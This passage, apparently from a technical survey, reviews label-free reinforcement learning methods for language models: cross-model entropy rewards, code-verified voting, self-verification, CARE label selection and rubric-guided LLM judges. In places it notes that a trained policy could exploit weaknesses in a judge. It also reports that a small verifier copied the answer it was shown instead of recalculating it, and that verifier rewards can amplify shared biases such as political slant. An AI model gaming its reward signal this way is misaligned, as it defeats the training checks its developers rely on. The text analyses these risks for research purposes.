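A model from another developer should have more independent errors than a copy. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a response according to how predictable a separate, frozen model finds it. If $\pi_\phi$ is that model, called the verifier, the reward for the token $y_t$ is

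$$r_t=\log \pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This is the same log-probability used in sequence-level entropy, except that it comes from another model. The two models may divide text into tokens differently, so the program matches their tokens by character position. It then compares responses at each position, so different parts of one response can have different advantages. The method needs no final answer to vote on and works on open-ended requests.

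The researchers trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, after discarding its responses and ratings. In most experiments the verifier was a version of Google's Gemma. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the models' responses to 805 requests, with ties counting as half a win. Qwen2.5-0.5B beat its original version in 71.4% of comparisons, and Llama-3.2-1B beat its own in 55.0%. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the figures were only 52.5% and 53.3%. The researchers also say their method matched DPO training on human-preference-style data, but their model won 44.0% of its comparisons with the DPO-trained model.

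The researchers compared several verifiers for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The win rate was 55.8% with a network with random weights, 63.0% with Qwen2.5-0.5B itself, and 70.0% with a much larger Gemma model. The Gemma model differs in size as well as family, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of independence. A larger Qwen verifier didn't improve on the small one, which somewhat supports the idea that family matters.

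If both models share a bias, the reward strengthens it. With the total log-probability as the reward, the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_\phi(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a political question has only two possible responses, one slanted and one neutral, and the starting model gives the slanted one 60% of the time. With $\beta=1$, a verifier that assigns the slanted response a probability of 30% reduces its share to 39%. A verifier that assigns it 60% raises its share to 69%, or to 77% with $\beta=0.5$. Any verifier that assigns the slanted response more than 50% raises its share, and even one that assigns it 55% raises the share to 65% at $\beta=1$.

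Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so many of their leanings probably overlap. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that long training could also pull a model towards the verifier's style. They didn't test this, and their evaluation measured general preference rather than bias. The method uses no labels for the training prompts, but developers generally use human judgements to tune a verifier like Gemma, so those judgements can influence the reward indirectly.

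### Letting code reweight the vote

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds evidence from running code to TTRL. For each rollout, a separate language model reads the problem and the proposed solution, then writes a Python program to calculate the answer. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, the rollout counts as verified and gets $\omega$ votes instead of one:

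$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1[a_i=a],\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\omega&\text{if verified}\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The default is $\omega=5$. If the verifier correctly calculates 80/0.8 every time on the discount question, the three rollouts that answered 100 get 15 votes and beat the five that answered 96. Even if the verifier confirms only one of the three, 100 wins by seven votes to five. But if it calculates 80 × 1.2, the wrong answer gets 25 votes and becomes harder to overturn.

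The paper reports that the unverified majority vote was correct on 65.0% of questions in MATH-500, 49.4% in AMC and 19.2% in AIME 2024, so harder benchmarks have a larger share of votes to correct. The table shows accuracy after training, in percent.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | TTRL | 15.8 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| | With tool verification | 20.8 | 50.9 | 74.6 |
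| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | TTRL | 13.3 | 31.3 | 61.6 |
| | With tool verification | 17.1 | 34.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | TTRL | 36.4 | 71.7 | 88.4 |
| | With tool verification | 40.0 | 74.2 | 89.5 |

The gains are largest on AIME, although 5 points there is only one and a half of its 30 problems. The gains on MATH-500 are smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. But every model improved on every benchmark, so the overall benefit is probably real.

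Running the code explains about half of the AIME gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Accuracy was 18.3% with a verifier of the same size that judged the solutions without running code. Giving verified answers ten votes instead of five, or ignoring unverified answers, made the results worse. The researchers think that relying too heavily on verified answers makes training vulnerable to the verifier's errors.

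The verifier's errors aren't independent of the trained model's, because the verifier sees the proposed solution. It is instructed to recalculate the answer from the problem, but a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often wrote a program that printed the answer it had been shown. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with that verifier averaged 14.3% accuracy, down from 15.7% with ordinary TTRL.

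Python reliably corrects arithmetic slips, which become more common as solutions get longer. It can't correct a verifier that misunderstands the problem, as when Chauhan and colleagues planted a misreading of "at most". Tool verification needs no gold labels, but the experiments tested it only for accuracy.

### When the model checks its own answer

He and colleagues tested self-verification as an example of an external reward. The model kept improving during training, without the collapse they had seen with intrinsic rewards. They describe this as preliminary evidence that external rewards can overcome the limits set by the model's initial confidence.

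That is encouraging for tasks with a mechanical check, but the check must not repeat the mistaken step. On the discount question, a model can test 96 by taking 20% off, which gives 76.80 instead of 80. This exposes the error because applying a discount doesn't depend on being able to reverse one. If the model instead checks by adding 20% to 80 again, it gets 96 and accepts the wrong answer.

No such shortcut exists for the misreading of "at most 9" as "fewer than 9", because any check that relies on the model's reading of the phrase will make the same mistake. Self-verification is label-free in both cases, but its errors are independent only when the check uses knowledge that the misconception hasn't affected. The experiment measured how stable training was and did not track what happened to a known misconception.

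### Buying a few true labels

People can supply answers that don't depend on the model's beliefs, but the training is then no longer label-free. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, ask how to spend a limited number of labels. Their measure, the corrective advantage gap, is the distance between the advantages $A_i$ from a gold label and the advantages $\tilde A_i$ from the vote:

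$$s=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G}(A_i-\tilde A_i)^2}$$

Correcting the label would change the update more when the gap is larger. The table applies the formula to four possible groups of ten answers to the discount question.

| Answers | Gap |
|---|---|
| Seven say 100, three say 96 | 0 |
| Three say 100, five say 96, two give other answers | 5.8 |
| None says 100, five say 96, five give other answers | 3.2 |
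| All ten say 96 | 0 |

The gap is largest when the vote is wrong but some responses are right, which is where a label helps most. If every response is 96, a label has no immediate effect because there is no correct response to reward. Choosing questions by this gap makes sense for getting the most accuracy out of a labeling budget, but the method would never select the questions on which the model most consistently gives the same wrong answer.

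Majority-vote training eventually collapsed with three Qwen3 models, but removing the questions with wrong majority votes kept it stable. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed undeserved rewards. Wang, Lu and colleagues then compared ways of choosing which wrong votes to correct. Choosing by the gap worked best, while training still collapsed when they chose at random or by how the answers were distributed.

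Calculating the gap requires the gold label, so the practical method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. It uses two small neural networks, which take the model's internal activations, response lengths and answer distribution as input. The first estimates how likely the vote is to be right. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimates, giving less weight to those with lower ones. The second network predicts the gap for the remaining questions, and CARE buys labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and discards the rest.

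With labels for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently outperformed TTRL on mathematics and logic problems and closed a substantial part of the gap to training with gold labels for every question. But 20% is a lot of labels for a loop that writes its own tasks. SeRL generates 7,500 problems per round, so each round would need 1,500 labels, three times the number of seed problems. Shafayat and colleagues needed labels for only 1% of their problems to decide when to stop training.

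CARE can also miss mistakes that most responses share, because it requests labels only for questions on which it rates the vote as unreliable. It then uses those labels to retrain its networks. If it accepts a vote for 96 because most responses agree, it gets no label that would reveal the mistake. The model's mistakes therefore affect which questions get labeled, even though the labels are independent of those mistakes. Using part of the labeling budget on a random sample of the accepted questions would help find such errors. The published comparisons measure accuracy and stability, so they don't establish how well CARE corrects a bias that many questions share.

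### Judging answers that have no key

None of the answer checks works for an essay or a piece of advice, where a model usually has to act as the judge. Yu and colleagues tested whether superficial features mislead such judges. They annotated 150 examples from RubricBench, a benchmark for judging responses, with 50 each for traps based on length, formatting and tone. Nine models had to choose the better response, with and without a rubric (an explicit list of criteria). The table shows how often four of them chose correctly.

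| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.82 | 0.36 → 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.24 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.54 → 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.94 | 0.50 → 0.84 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on average. Without a rubric, most of the judges scored about that, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored clearly lower, so the traps were misleading it. All nine judges improved with a rubric. Each type of trap had only 50 examples, so small differences between judges mean little, but the improvement is too large and consistent to be chance.

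If the response preferred by the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0, the misleading responses would average 0.64 without a rubric and the better ones 0.36. With a rubric, the averages would be 0.25 and 0.75, so training on these pairs would discourage the superficial feature instead of encouraging it. The test didn't include any training, though, and a policy could learn to exploit any weaknesses that remain in the judge.

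Of these remedies, only this one was tested directly on specific biases. But all three biases concern style, and a rubric corrects only what its criteria cover. A rubric with criteria for clear reasoning and relevant evidence could still give a higher score to a politically slanted answer.

Whether the method is label-free also depends on who writes the rubric. Human-written criteria bring in outside judgement, although one rubric can cover many responses. In SCOPE, the model writes its own marking schemes using a Wikipedia article. The article can supply facts that the model lacks, but the model still decides which facts to include, so it may leave out a criterion that would expose its mistake.
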